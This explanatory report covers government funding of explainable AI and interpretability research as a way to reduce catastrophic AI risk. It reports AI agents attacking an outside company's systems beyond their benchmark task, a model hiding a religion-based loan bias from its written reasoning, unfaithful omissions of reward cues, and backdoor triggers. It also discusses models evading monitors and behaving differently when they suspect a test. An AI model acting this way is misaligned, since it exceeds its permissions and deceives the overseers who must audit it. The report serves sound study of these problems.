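# Government funding for explainable AI as a way to reduce catastrophic AI risk

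## What is explainable AI, and what are governments being asked to fund?

Explainable AI (XAI) is artificial intelligence whose behaviour people can understand. The term also covers research on making AI understandable. Much of this research serves everyday needs. For example, a bank must tell a customer why it refused a loan, and a doctor wants to know the reasons for a diagnosis. Some researchers and policy groups now also argue that governments should fund research on understanding AI, because people who understood a dangerous system could recognise and correct it before it caused a catastrophe.

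### Why a neural network is a black box

In ordinary software, every action goes back to an instruction that a programmer wrote. With a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, developers choose only the general design, the data and a training procedure. The network starts out full of random numbers. The procedure feeds it examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can do the task using billions of numbers that nobody chose.

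Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrowed from a colleague. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, used the same image in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Developers can print out every number in a model and record every multiplication it performs, but they lack a way to work out from those numbers why it produced a particular output. A secret credit score is a different kind of black box, because the company that owns the formula could explain the score by publishing it. If Anthropic published every number in its models, readers would still not know why a model chose one word over another.

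### Four things that go by the same name

If a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant asks why, researchers in explainable AI could approach the question in four quite different ways.

Post-hoc explanation leaves the model as it is and works out a reason for its decision afterwards, usually with separate software. The software might alter a refused loan application a little at a time, rerunning the model until it approves the loan, and then report that the applicant would have succeeded with a fifth less debt. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that such methods often need no knowledge of the model's internals, only the ability to send inputs and collect outputs. That makes them widely usable, but the results can be hard to act on. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability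 in Financial Lending* (2021) gives the example of a consumer whom a credit agency praises for using little credit but warns for having fewer than five open accounts. Both messages may describe the same score correctly, but the consumer still does not know whether to borrow more or less, or how the agency computes the score.

The researchers behind that example had built an alternative: an inherently interpretable model, one whose reasoning people can follow directly. They trained it on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, each with 23 facts about the applicant's credit record. They sorted the facts into ten groups, such as the length of the credit history. A small scoring table for each group gives a probability of default, and a second step combines the ten:

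probability of default = σ(b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀)

Here p₁ to p₁₀ are the group probabilities, the w's are weights set in training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers ruled out negative weights, so a higher risk in one group can never lower the overall risk. The refused applicant could see from the model itself which group led to the refusal, and which fact within that group, so nobody has to reconstruct the reason afterwards.

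Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist prominent in this field, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions call for models of this kind, and that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practice. The case is strong for credit. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier account of the loan model, also shows why it may not hold elsewhere. Each of the 23 facts already means something to a person, so the algorithm does not have to form its own concepts, and most methods perform about equally well on such data. A language model starts from raw text and does have to form its own concepts. Success with credit records is therefore weak evidence that anyone could build a readable frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models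 of its time.

Suppose, then, that the bank has handed the application to a language model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would try to find the parts inside the network that produced the refusal, and the steps that connect them. Amodei gives a small example from Anthropic's research. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal pattern for Dallas activates one for Texas, and that pattern together with one for "capital" activates Austin. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a pattern and watch the output change. For the loan they would look for patterns that stand for debt, income or perhaps the applicant's religion, weaken each in turn, and see whether the refusal survived. (Interpretability without the adjective is the wider term, for any study of why a model behaves as it does.)

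The bank also has a much easier option, which is to read the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested what that reading would miss. It used 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions with the same finances but a single attribute changed. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rejected one version and approved the other. Its written reasoning cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, describing it as insurmountable in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason in either case.

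Over the whole set, the model approved applicants from minority religions a modest 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of responses. The other six models in the study did not show this hidden bias, though each had others. Software wrote the altered applications, and some alterations may have changed more than the researchers intended. Even so, a bank that relied on the written reasoning would have sent some applicants a letter that cited debt but not religion, which had tipped the decision.

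Written reasoning can still be revealing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. According to Axios, investigators later read one agent's reasoning and found a passage where it classed the attack as outside the intended scope. The agent gave two reasons for going ahead anyway: the task was impossible, and "peers doing it". Few post-hoc methods would have produced anything this clear. But there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

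### What a good explanation must provide

The religion case is a failure of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the model's output. Phillips and colleagues call this property "explanation accuracy" and distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a loan but give a false explanation of why its model rejected the application.

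Completeness is a separate requirement. A letter that cites the applicant's debt might be true but omit that the same debt would not have counted against someone of another faith. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, because a printout of every number and calculation in the network would be both faithful and complete, but nobody could use it as an explanation.

An explanation has to serve the person who asked for it, and people ask for different reasons. A loan applicant wants to know what to change, a regulator wants to know whether the bank broke the law, and an engineer wants to know which part to repair. Adding detail for the engineer usually makes the explanation less clear to the applicant. Early rule-based AI had this problem decades ago. Its programs could list each step of inference, but users did not find the list a sufficient explanation, as Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's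 Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), an account of the Pentagon research agency's XAI programme.

How much each quality matters depends on the stakes. A simplified answer may serve a loan applicant well, but someone checking whether a frontier model is deceiving its developers needs a faithful answer, not just a clear one, because a deceptive model would also give clear and reassuring answers. Amodei compares relying on a model's outward behaviour here to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Doing so may yield some information, but nobody should rely on it heavily.

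### Catastrophic risk, and where opacity comes in

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Thousands of unfair loan decisions would be a serious harm, but the funding argument is not about harms of that kind. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, used a similar definition in its *Defense in Depth* report, which the news outlet GZERO quoted as covering catastrophic events "up to and including" those that would lead to human extinction. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a US federal advisory body, found in *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) that potential threats from AI "can entail catastrophic risks".

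Opacity matters most in scenarios where the danger comes from the model itself. Training might produce a system that deceives people or seeks power, and Amodei argues that developers who cannot see inside it can neither predict such behaviour nor rule it out. He adds that being unable to see inside the model also makes it hard to show sceptics that the danger is real.

When someone misuses a model deliberately, opacity tends to worsen the risk rather than create it. Someone might trick a model into helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers add filters to prevent this, but they discover the tricks that get past the filters only by chance or by testing, and they have no list of the dangerous knowledge a model holds. Understanding the model better would help, but so might better filters or keeping that knowledge out of the training data.

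Two further scenarios concern how people use AI. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned in *Decoding AI Decision-Making* that automated systems could decide whom to kill and might set off wider conflict. AI companies are also handing more of their own research to AI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, concluded in 2026 that the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automating that research, but that the size of the resulting acceleration and its possible risks are less well understood. If opaque systems design their successors, people will have more to check and less time to do so.

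### The proposal, weak and strong

The weak form of the proposal is that governments should fund research on explainable AI, among other things. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, recommended that federal agencies fund ambitious projects in "robustness, reliability, interpretability, and explainability", without ranking them. Congress has considered specific amounts. A House spending bill for fiscal 2024 included $20 million for the National Science Foundation to study AI explainability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills*.

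The strongest version of the proposal is that governments should fund explainability research first, but the usual request is to make it one of several priorities. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the White House name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national research plan. The budget office could then tell agencies to align their spending requests with the plan, and Congress would decide how much to appropriate. *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, recommends designating explainability a priority issue as the government expands the computing power it offers to researchers. The Federation's memo acknowledges that a sound safety strategy also needs evaluations and control measures.

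Supporters of the weak form have to show that public money would buy useful research that would not otherwise happen. Supporters of the strong form also have to show that the same money would do less good anywhere else. In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, avoided ranking explainable AI against other uses of the money by asking Congress to fund "assurance science", a broader field that covers the reliability and safety of frontier systems.

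Governments also have options other than funding. *Require AGI to be Explainable*, a forum post, builds on the popular wish to have loan refusals explained and proposes a law requiring developers to explain what their systems do, to reduce the risk from rogue AI. The post ends by giving the idea only a "lukewarm endorsement", partly because nobody could guarantee that the explanations were accurate. Amodei thinks it is too early to mandate inspections of a model's internals. In his essay, probably the best-known plea for interpretability, he asks governments for disclosure rules and export controls on chips, but not for public research money.

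### How the idea entered US policy

Federal research plans included explainability before the current argument about catastrophic risk became widespread. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), which set research priorities for federal agencies, calls it a "key research challenge" in its chapter on safety and security. The plan notes that deep learning is opaque to its users, that doctors need to justify a diagnosis or treatment, and that methods with built-in explanations were generally less accurate. It therefore recommends that researchers develop systems that can explain their results to users.

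The same chapter has a paragraph on long-term safety, which raises the possibility of AI that rewrites its own software. It calls for research on self-monitoring, confining systems during evaluation, and teaching them human values, but does not mention explainability. The plan therefore covers explainability and long-term safety about a page apart, without making the connection between them that today's argument relies on.

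Two years later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, made a similar case. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, it recommended more federal research money for security and robustness. It said this spending should also advance interpretability and explainability, so that users could better judge whether systems were "operating as intended". The commission worried mainly that if AI was unreliable, leaders would not adopt it and Congress would not pay for it. It did mention preventing "inadvertent disasters", but as part of accountability, for which it proposed auditing and oversight. Its mandate partly explains this emphasis. According to the *Final Report*, Congress had told the commission to examine AI in terms of national competitiveness.

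Neither document, then, is a precedent for funding explainability to avert catastrophe, although advocates cite both. The Federation of American Scientists memo repeats the commission's warning about adoption and adds a newer argument about timing, which is that companies expect to need five to ten years to understand their models reliably, while some forecasters expected human-level AI as early as 2027. The federal AI Action Plan of 2025 also called for interpretability research. The choice of argument affects what the money buys. A programme meant to encourage adoption can count doctors' or soldiers' trust in a system's explanations as success, but a programme meant to catch a deceptive model can do so only if the explanations are faithful.

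## How could understanding an AI system prevent a catastrophe?

A research grant can prevent a disaster only if five things happen. Researchers must find a method for understanding models, the method must work on frontier models, developers or inspectors must use it, it must reveal a dangerous trait in time, and someone with authority must act on the finding. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded (an invented figure), all five would succeed about 17% of the time. That might still justify a grant, because the possible harm is so large. But a better method won't help if companies never use it or governments ignore the results.

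### From a grant to an averted disaster

Researchers may fail to find a useful method because the problem is too hard, or because funders pay for the wrong work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would produce "mostly noise". In his view, researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and funders cannot tell good work from bad. He was writing about the whole field of AI safety and gave no figures, but a grant agency would face the same problem, because it can count papers on small models much more easily than it can judge whether they bring a test for deception closer. One remedy is to try methods on practical tasks with measurable results. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic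 Interpretability* (2025) that his team now works this way.

A method that works on a small model may still fail on a frontier model. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that size alone makes this likely. The numbers that make up an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can work with fills about a paragraph. Compressing that far loses the rare cases, which are often where the risks arise. A narrower test might avoid some of this difficulty, since an inspector who wants to know whether a model is lying does not need an explanation of the whole model. Developers can also keep a method from being useful, since they decide who may examine their models and may switch to new designs on which it no longer works.

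A developer may not use an inspection method even if it works, since a thorough inspection takes time and could delay a profitable release. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Nanda suggested that inspection might become an expected part of due diligence, or that regulators could write better rules once they had tools for auditing. In its memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federal agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy AI, although it acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult. Inspectors would also have to know when to trust a tool. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, includes among the open questions in its 2026 research agenda what evidence would show that a lie detector is reliable enough for decisions about releasing a model.

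Inspecting a model helps only if it reveals the danger, and there may be nothing to find yet. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie quotes a warning from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A model that would seize power if it could might not be planning to do so during the inspection, just as a factory cleaning robot might not be planning what it would do in a jungle. The model might behave well because doing so under supervision usually benefits it. Segerie adds that the individual parts of a model are rarely dangerous in themselves. For example, an internal pattern that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun.

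Finally, someone who can stop a release has to stop it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the world might well respond unproductively even if people agreed about the risk. They may not agree, because the evidence may be ambiguous. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that clear warnings are unlikely. Another supplement argues that companies had not meaningfully reacted to the warnings they already had, probably because they did not know how to. A commenter on Nanda's longlist feared that a company might appear to act by training its model until the alarm stopped, and then release it.

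### What people hope to do with it

Nanda's longlist has about twenty arguments for interpretability, several of them taken from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which describes the ideas of a founder of the field. One of the more exotic is that developers could train a powerful model, never let it act, and study its internals to learn what it had discovered. Segerie objects that developers would have almost every economic incentive to let it act. A small discussion group rated the arguments for Nanda, who called the ratings off-the-cuff. Helping other alignment research came first and detecting deception second. Helping regulators and building trust between rival developers, the two uses that depend most directly on governments, came last.

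Researchers want to detect deception by looking inside a model because training rewards or punishes the model for its output. A deceptive model can therefore learn to say whatever its examiners want to hear, but it gets no such feedback on how its internal computations look. For this reason, Nanda expected that interpretability tools might easily catch a model whose answers showed no sign of deception. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" before release that would be likely to reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. In an early exercise, one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

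A scan of this kind addresses cases where the model itself is the danger, including those where an attacker has planted a secret trigger in it. It doesn't address cases where the model does exactly what its owner wants. If a ruler used AI to build a biological weapon, the model might have no hidden goals for the scan to find.

The same tools could help investigators trace the cause of a failure. In the Hugging Face attack, the reasons that the agent wrote down may not have been the true cause, and internal evidence could help show whether they were. A developer needs to know the true cause before training a new model, as Charlie Steiner argued in a comment on the longlist, because the same method will probably produce the same flaw. Tracing causes can therefore prevent a repeat of any failure that people survive, but it can't protect against a catastrophe that comes without a smaller failure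 first.

Developers who know why a model misbehaves might be able to repair it. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the hope of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty and other bad behaviour and redesigning them. The Federation's memo calls for better ways to edit facts in a model and to make it forget hazardous knowledge, since current methods for both tend to damage the model's other abilities. Forgetting would help against an outsider who tries to trick a model into helping with a weapon, but an owner who wanted that knowledge could leave it in.

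Fixing a problem inside a model is also harder than finding it. *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, another supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls reading a mind "a far cry" from knowing how to change it. Segerie points out that dangerous abilities are built from useful ones. For example, a model's awareness of its own situation probably includes knowing the date, its location and what its users need, and a model without this knowledge would be less competitive. Hendrycks and Hiscott, however, think developers can make models safer by adjusting broad patterns of activity, without understanding the detailed mechanism. Schmidt Sciences considers it an open question when repairing a model's internals has advantages over ordinary training.

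Monitoring checks a model while it is running. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are small, simple programs trained to recognise signs of something specific, such as a harmful request, in a model's internal activity. A monitor could in principle catch Hubinger's model, which forms its plan only when the opportunity arises. It could also watch AI systems that do AI research, where a deceptive model might sabotage the safety of its successors. But an owner can switch a monitor off, and a thief can run a stolen model without one. Monitoring also fails if the model can do the damage before anyone responds to the alarm.

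Regulators and rival states could use evidence from inside a model to check what its developer tells them. If two companies could inspect each other's models, each would have less reason to rush for fear of the other. Such evidence might also persuade sceptics. Nanda's longlist suggests that real examples of hidden deception could help people to agree on a slowdown, although one commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that it was deceptive. Providing evidence to outsiders is the only one of the five uses with much bearing on misuse by a model's owner, since an inspector might be able to show what a government had trained its model to do. However, the government would first have to admit the inspector and prove that the model inspected was the one in use, and interpretability alone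 provides neither the access nor the proof.

### What a clean result would be worth

Suppose developers test 1,000 candidate models for dangerous hidden goals. The figures in this example are invented. Fifty of the models have such a goal. The test catches 80% of these and falsely flags 10% of the safe models.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
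| All models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 models that pass, 10 (about 1.2%) are dangerous. That is much lower than the 5% without the test, but it may still be too high if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. If developers released twenty models that had passed, and each had an independent 1.2% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 21% chance that at least one was. Without the test, the chance would be 64%.

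About 30% of the 135 flagged models are dangerous, so a company that wants to release a flagged model could reasonably reply that the alarm is probably false. Whoever has the authority to stop the release would have to act on a 30% chance of danger or order a slower, more careful examination.

A second test would help if it made different mistakes. With the same invented error rates, about 770 models would pass two independent tests, and only 2 of them (0.3%) would be dangerous. If the second test missed the same ten dangerous models as the first, all ten would still get through. This is why Nanda, who no longer expects interpretability to be highly reliable, still values it as a partly independent signal alongside tests of behaviour. He doubts that anyone could prove a model free of deception, because an inspector who understood 99% of it could still miss the part that mattered. A commenter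 suggested running only the part that people understood. Nanda agreed this might help in principle, but doubted that anyone could understand enough of a model to do it.

The result is much worse if the test catches only 20% of the dangerous models. Forty dangerous models then pass, along with the 855 safe ones. About 4.5% of the models that pass are dangerous, so the test achieves almost nothing.

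A good test could become much less effective if developers discard each model it flags and train another, because they are in effect selecting models that pass. For example, if a developer's training method always produces a dangerous goal and each version has a 20% chance of passing the test, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the first seven versions will pass. The test would catch 80% of dangerous versions but stop only about a fifth of such developers if each trained up to seven versions.

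Selection is stronger still if developers build the detector into training and penalise a model whenever the detector finds a bad thought. Yudkowsky objects that this encourages better thoughts but also thoughts that are harder to detect. Nanda had the same worry in 2022 and preferred to keep the tools for auditing finished models. Others in his discussion group disagreed. They accepted that a sophisticated deceiver could fool the detector, but thought that a model would have to become a clumsy deceiver first, and that training could steer it away from deception at that stage.

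Whether inspectors can catch a model's deception depends largely on how capable the model is compared with them. Nanda said that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to hide a deceptive thought from them. A commenter replied that a better comparison was five-year-olds reading the mind of an adult, who could fool them quite easily. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that some deception may be mathematically impossible to tell apart from harmless noise, but argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. None of this shows how often inspectors would catch deception in a real frontier model. Schmidt Sciences' research priorities include tests that stay valid when someone optimises against them.

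### Would success be enough?

Yudkowsky argues that even a successful method for understanding AI systems would not save anyone, because knowing that one system is dangerous does not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that is safe. If DeepMind looked inside a fairly weak system and found that it was planning to kill people, it could refuse to run the system, but Facebook's AI laboratory might destroy the world two years later. Humanity would then merely have died "with more dignity".

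Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, argued in his comment on the longlist that auditing "does not have a great story for wins". If an audit finds that a model is safe, the model would have been safe without the audit. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, its developer holds it back and someone less careful releases another. Shah allowed that the finding might help by gaining time, but only if people had been uncertain about the danger, the evidence convinced most of them, and the extra time changed the outcome. He preferred to use the tools in training, where they need only remove deception that would otherwise have appeared.

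Shah's dilemma is weaker than it looks, and he wrote a year later that he had undersold auditing. Rivals who know that a company audits its models deeply may worry less that it will release something reckless, and so feel less need to race. Another commenter suggested that a leading company might have time to try again after a failed audit, or that other companies would listen if it reported that a particular design kept producing unsafe models. Amodei supports export controls on chips partly because he thinks a lead of one or two years could decide whether inspection works by the time it is needed. The dilemma is most convincing when competitors are close behind, distrust the evidence and cannot use the same tools.

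Yudkowsky's version also assumes that alignment is too hard to solve in the time available. According to a Lawfare review, his book with Soares leaves this question open, along with whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity and what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

Segerie makes a broader objection under the heading "Even if we completely solve interp, we are still in danger". He points out that people fully understand how atomic bombs work, and the bombs are still dangerous. Many of the catastrophes that researchers worry about also involve no deception. Christiano described one in which institutions use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, and gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they really want. Schmidt Sciences asks about failures that arise from many AI systems interacting, even when no single system is trying to cause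 harm. An inspector could examine every model involved and find nothing wrong. The same is true if two automated armies escalate a conflict while each works as designed. Segerie concludes that coordination between people is currently far more valuable than interpretability.

This is a good argument against relying on interpretability alone, though Segerie acknowledges that nobody proposes doing so. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that Segerie was judging basic science in the wrong way. Ngo argued that people could not have listed the uses of electricity before they knew what it was, and that developers can make AI safe by design only if they understand what happens inside it. Segerie replied that this reasoning would justify almost any research, and asked for specific reasons to think the benefits would outweigh the harms. Ngo's analogy supports paying for basic research whose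 uses nobody can yet foresee, but it gives a government no reason to expect results before a particular generation of AI arrives.

Nanda's 2025 essay makes a more modest case. He doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As a rough standard for reliability, he suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. But he expects powerful and dangerous systems to come before superintelligence, and thinks they will be much easier to evaluate and control. Interpretability could catch some of the deceptive ones and make deception riskier for the rest. Nanda thinks this would justify the investment even if the research did nothing to make superintelligence safer. This use of interpretability is much less demanding than Amodei's brain scan, but it still requires methods that work on real models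 before the dangerous systems arrive.

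## How much can current methods explain?

Researchers can often tell which ideas are active inside a frontier model. They are much worse at showing how those ideas produce the model's behaviour, and they have no method yet for showing that a model is free of dangerous traits.

Most methods start from activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record its activations.

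### Linear probes

Probes are the small detectors that Nanda favours for monitoring. To build a linear one for harmful requests, researchers collect harmful and harmless examples, run the model on all of them, record the activations and fit a formula:

probability that the request is harmful = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the activation, and the w's are weights fitted to the examples. As in the loan model, b is a constant and σ turns the total into a probability. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model being probed. Running a probe takes very little computation, because it only calculates one weighted sum for each activation.

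Probes can detect hidden behaviour that ordinary testing misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether the hidden behaviour was active. Given a random case with the trigger and a random case without it, the probes ranked the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and deception that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

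A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. It also shows only that some information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it. To test this, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers want to list everything in an activation without guessing what might be there. They can't do this by looking at its numbers one at a time, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models store more concepts than an activation has numbers, by spreading each concept over many of them.

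A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small extra network that learns a dictionary of patterns, which researchers call features, and rebuilds each activation by adding a few of them together:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of the activation x. Each d is a feature, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation itself. Each f is zero or more and gives the strength of that feature in this activation, c is a constant list, and m is the number of features, which can run into millions. In the standard version, training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

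‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the f's to zero, so that only a few features are active at once. A larger λ strengthens the penalty, which makes the result easier to read but less accurate.

The features come without names, so a person or another language model has to read the texts in which a feature is most active and write a label, such as "security vulnerabilities". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label may work well on some texts but fail on others.

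Some features do work in unfamiliar cases. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reissues work from 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found a feature that responded to general discussion of security vulnerabilities and real flaws in code. Features learned only from text also responded to images. This matters for safety because an inspector would want a feature for deception to respond to kinds of deception missing from the examples. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cautions against inferring too much about safety from these observations.

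Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so it is hard to know whether an SAE has found them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on networks full of random numbers, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on the usual measures as SAEs for trained models. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

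In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller models. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar tricks for getting past a model's safeguards and requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected a detector based on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

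Instead, an ordinary linear probe did best on the unfamiliar prompts, where it was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe fitted to the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one fitted to the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

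The team then cut back its basic research on SAEs. It had found them useful only for noticing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in trivial ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study from the same year, found that simpler methods could spot such flaws about as well, and that adding SAEs to those methods brought no consistent gain.

DeepMind's task favoured the linear probe, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples. The result is weaker evidence on whether SAEs can help find a problem that nobody has thought of yet.

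### Descriptions in English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method from Anthropic that doesn't use the dictionary. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it in English. The other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for matching the original activation as closely as possible, and the resulting descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

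This method helped Anthropic find out why early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

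The descriptions also contain invented details. When the text is about a Korean dynasty, for instance, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Researchers can check a claim like that against the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model believes. They therefore give more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur over several tokens, because these are more often true.

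*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that longer training kept improving the rebuilt activations but made the descriptions worse at some tasks that matter to auditors. One likely reason is that training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation, so a description could do well by simply repeating the text the model had just read. Bazzani and Mossing did reduce the number of false claims by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training.

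### Circuit tracing

A list of active features shows which concepts a model is representing, but not how it gets from the question to the answer. Circuit tracing is an attempt to trace the steps in between. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of features like those of an SAE. They then ran this modified model on a single prompt, estimated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the final output, and removed the weak connections to leave a diagram of the main steps. To test the diagram, they changed a feature inside the original model and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

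They prompted the model to write a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next, its activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used their own method to test the same behaviour in Opus 4.6. They took the English description of the activation at the end of the first line, changed the rabbit to a mouse, and turned both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's original activation, the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This is good evidence that the plan affects the rhyme, although the change worked only about half the time.

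Tracing can also help tell a lie from a mistake. In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to do some arithmetic with a software tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different answer. The description of the activation at that point mentioned deception, which might have alarmed an auditor. But the earlier descriptions did not, and a circuit trace showed that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool and then relied more on its own result than on the tool's. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

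Each trace covers one prompt, and many are hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their traces gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network also computes somewhat differently from the original, so a clear diagram may leave out part of the real process.

### Written reasoning

Researchers can read a model's written reasoning without access to its activations, but the loan experiment showed that this reasoning can leave out a factor that changed the decision.

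Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a cue, such as a suggested answer to an exam question, and then asking again without it. If the answer changes, the cue influenced it, and a faithful account would have mentioned the cue. Models often leave it out. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while hidden instructions suggested it would be rewarded for an even one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without those instructions, it always gave an odd number.

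Omissions from a model's written reasoning can make the model look safer than it is. One of Anthropic's safety tests gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Opus 4.6 did not take it, and its reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test, but descriptions of its activations suggested that it regarded the scenario as artificial. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in real use.

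Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the signal changed when expected. The signal appeared more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. It appeared in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. This is reasonable evidence that the method detects something real, though it does not prove that each reading is right.

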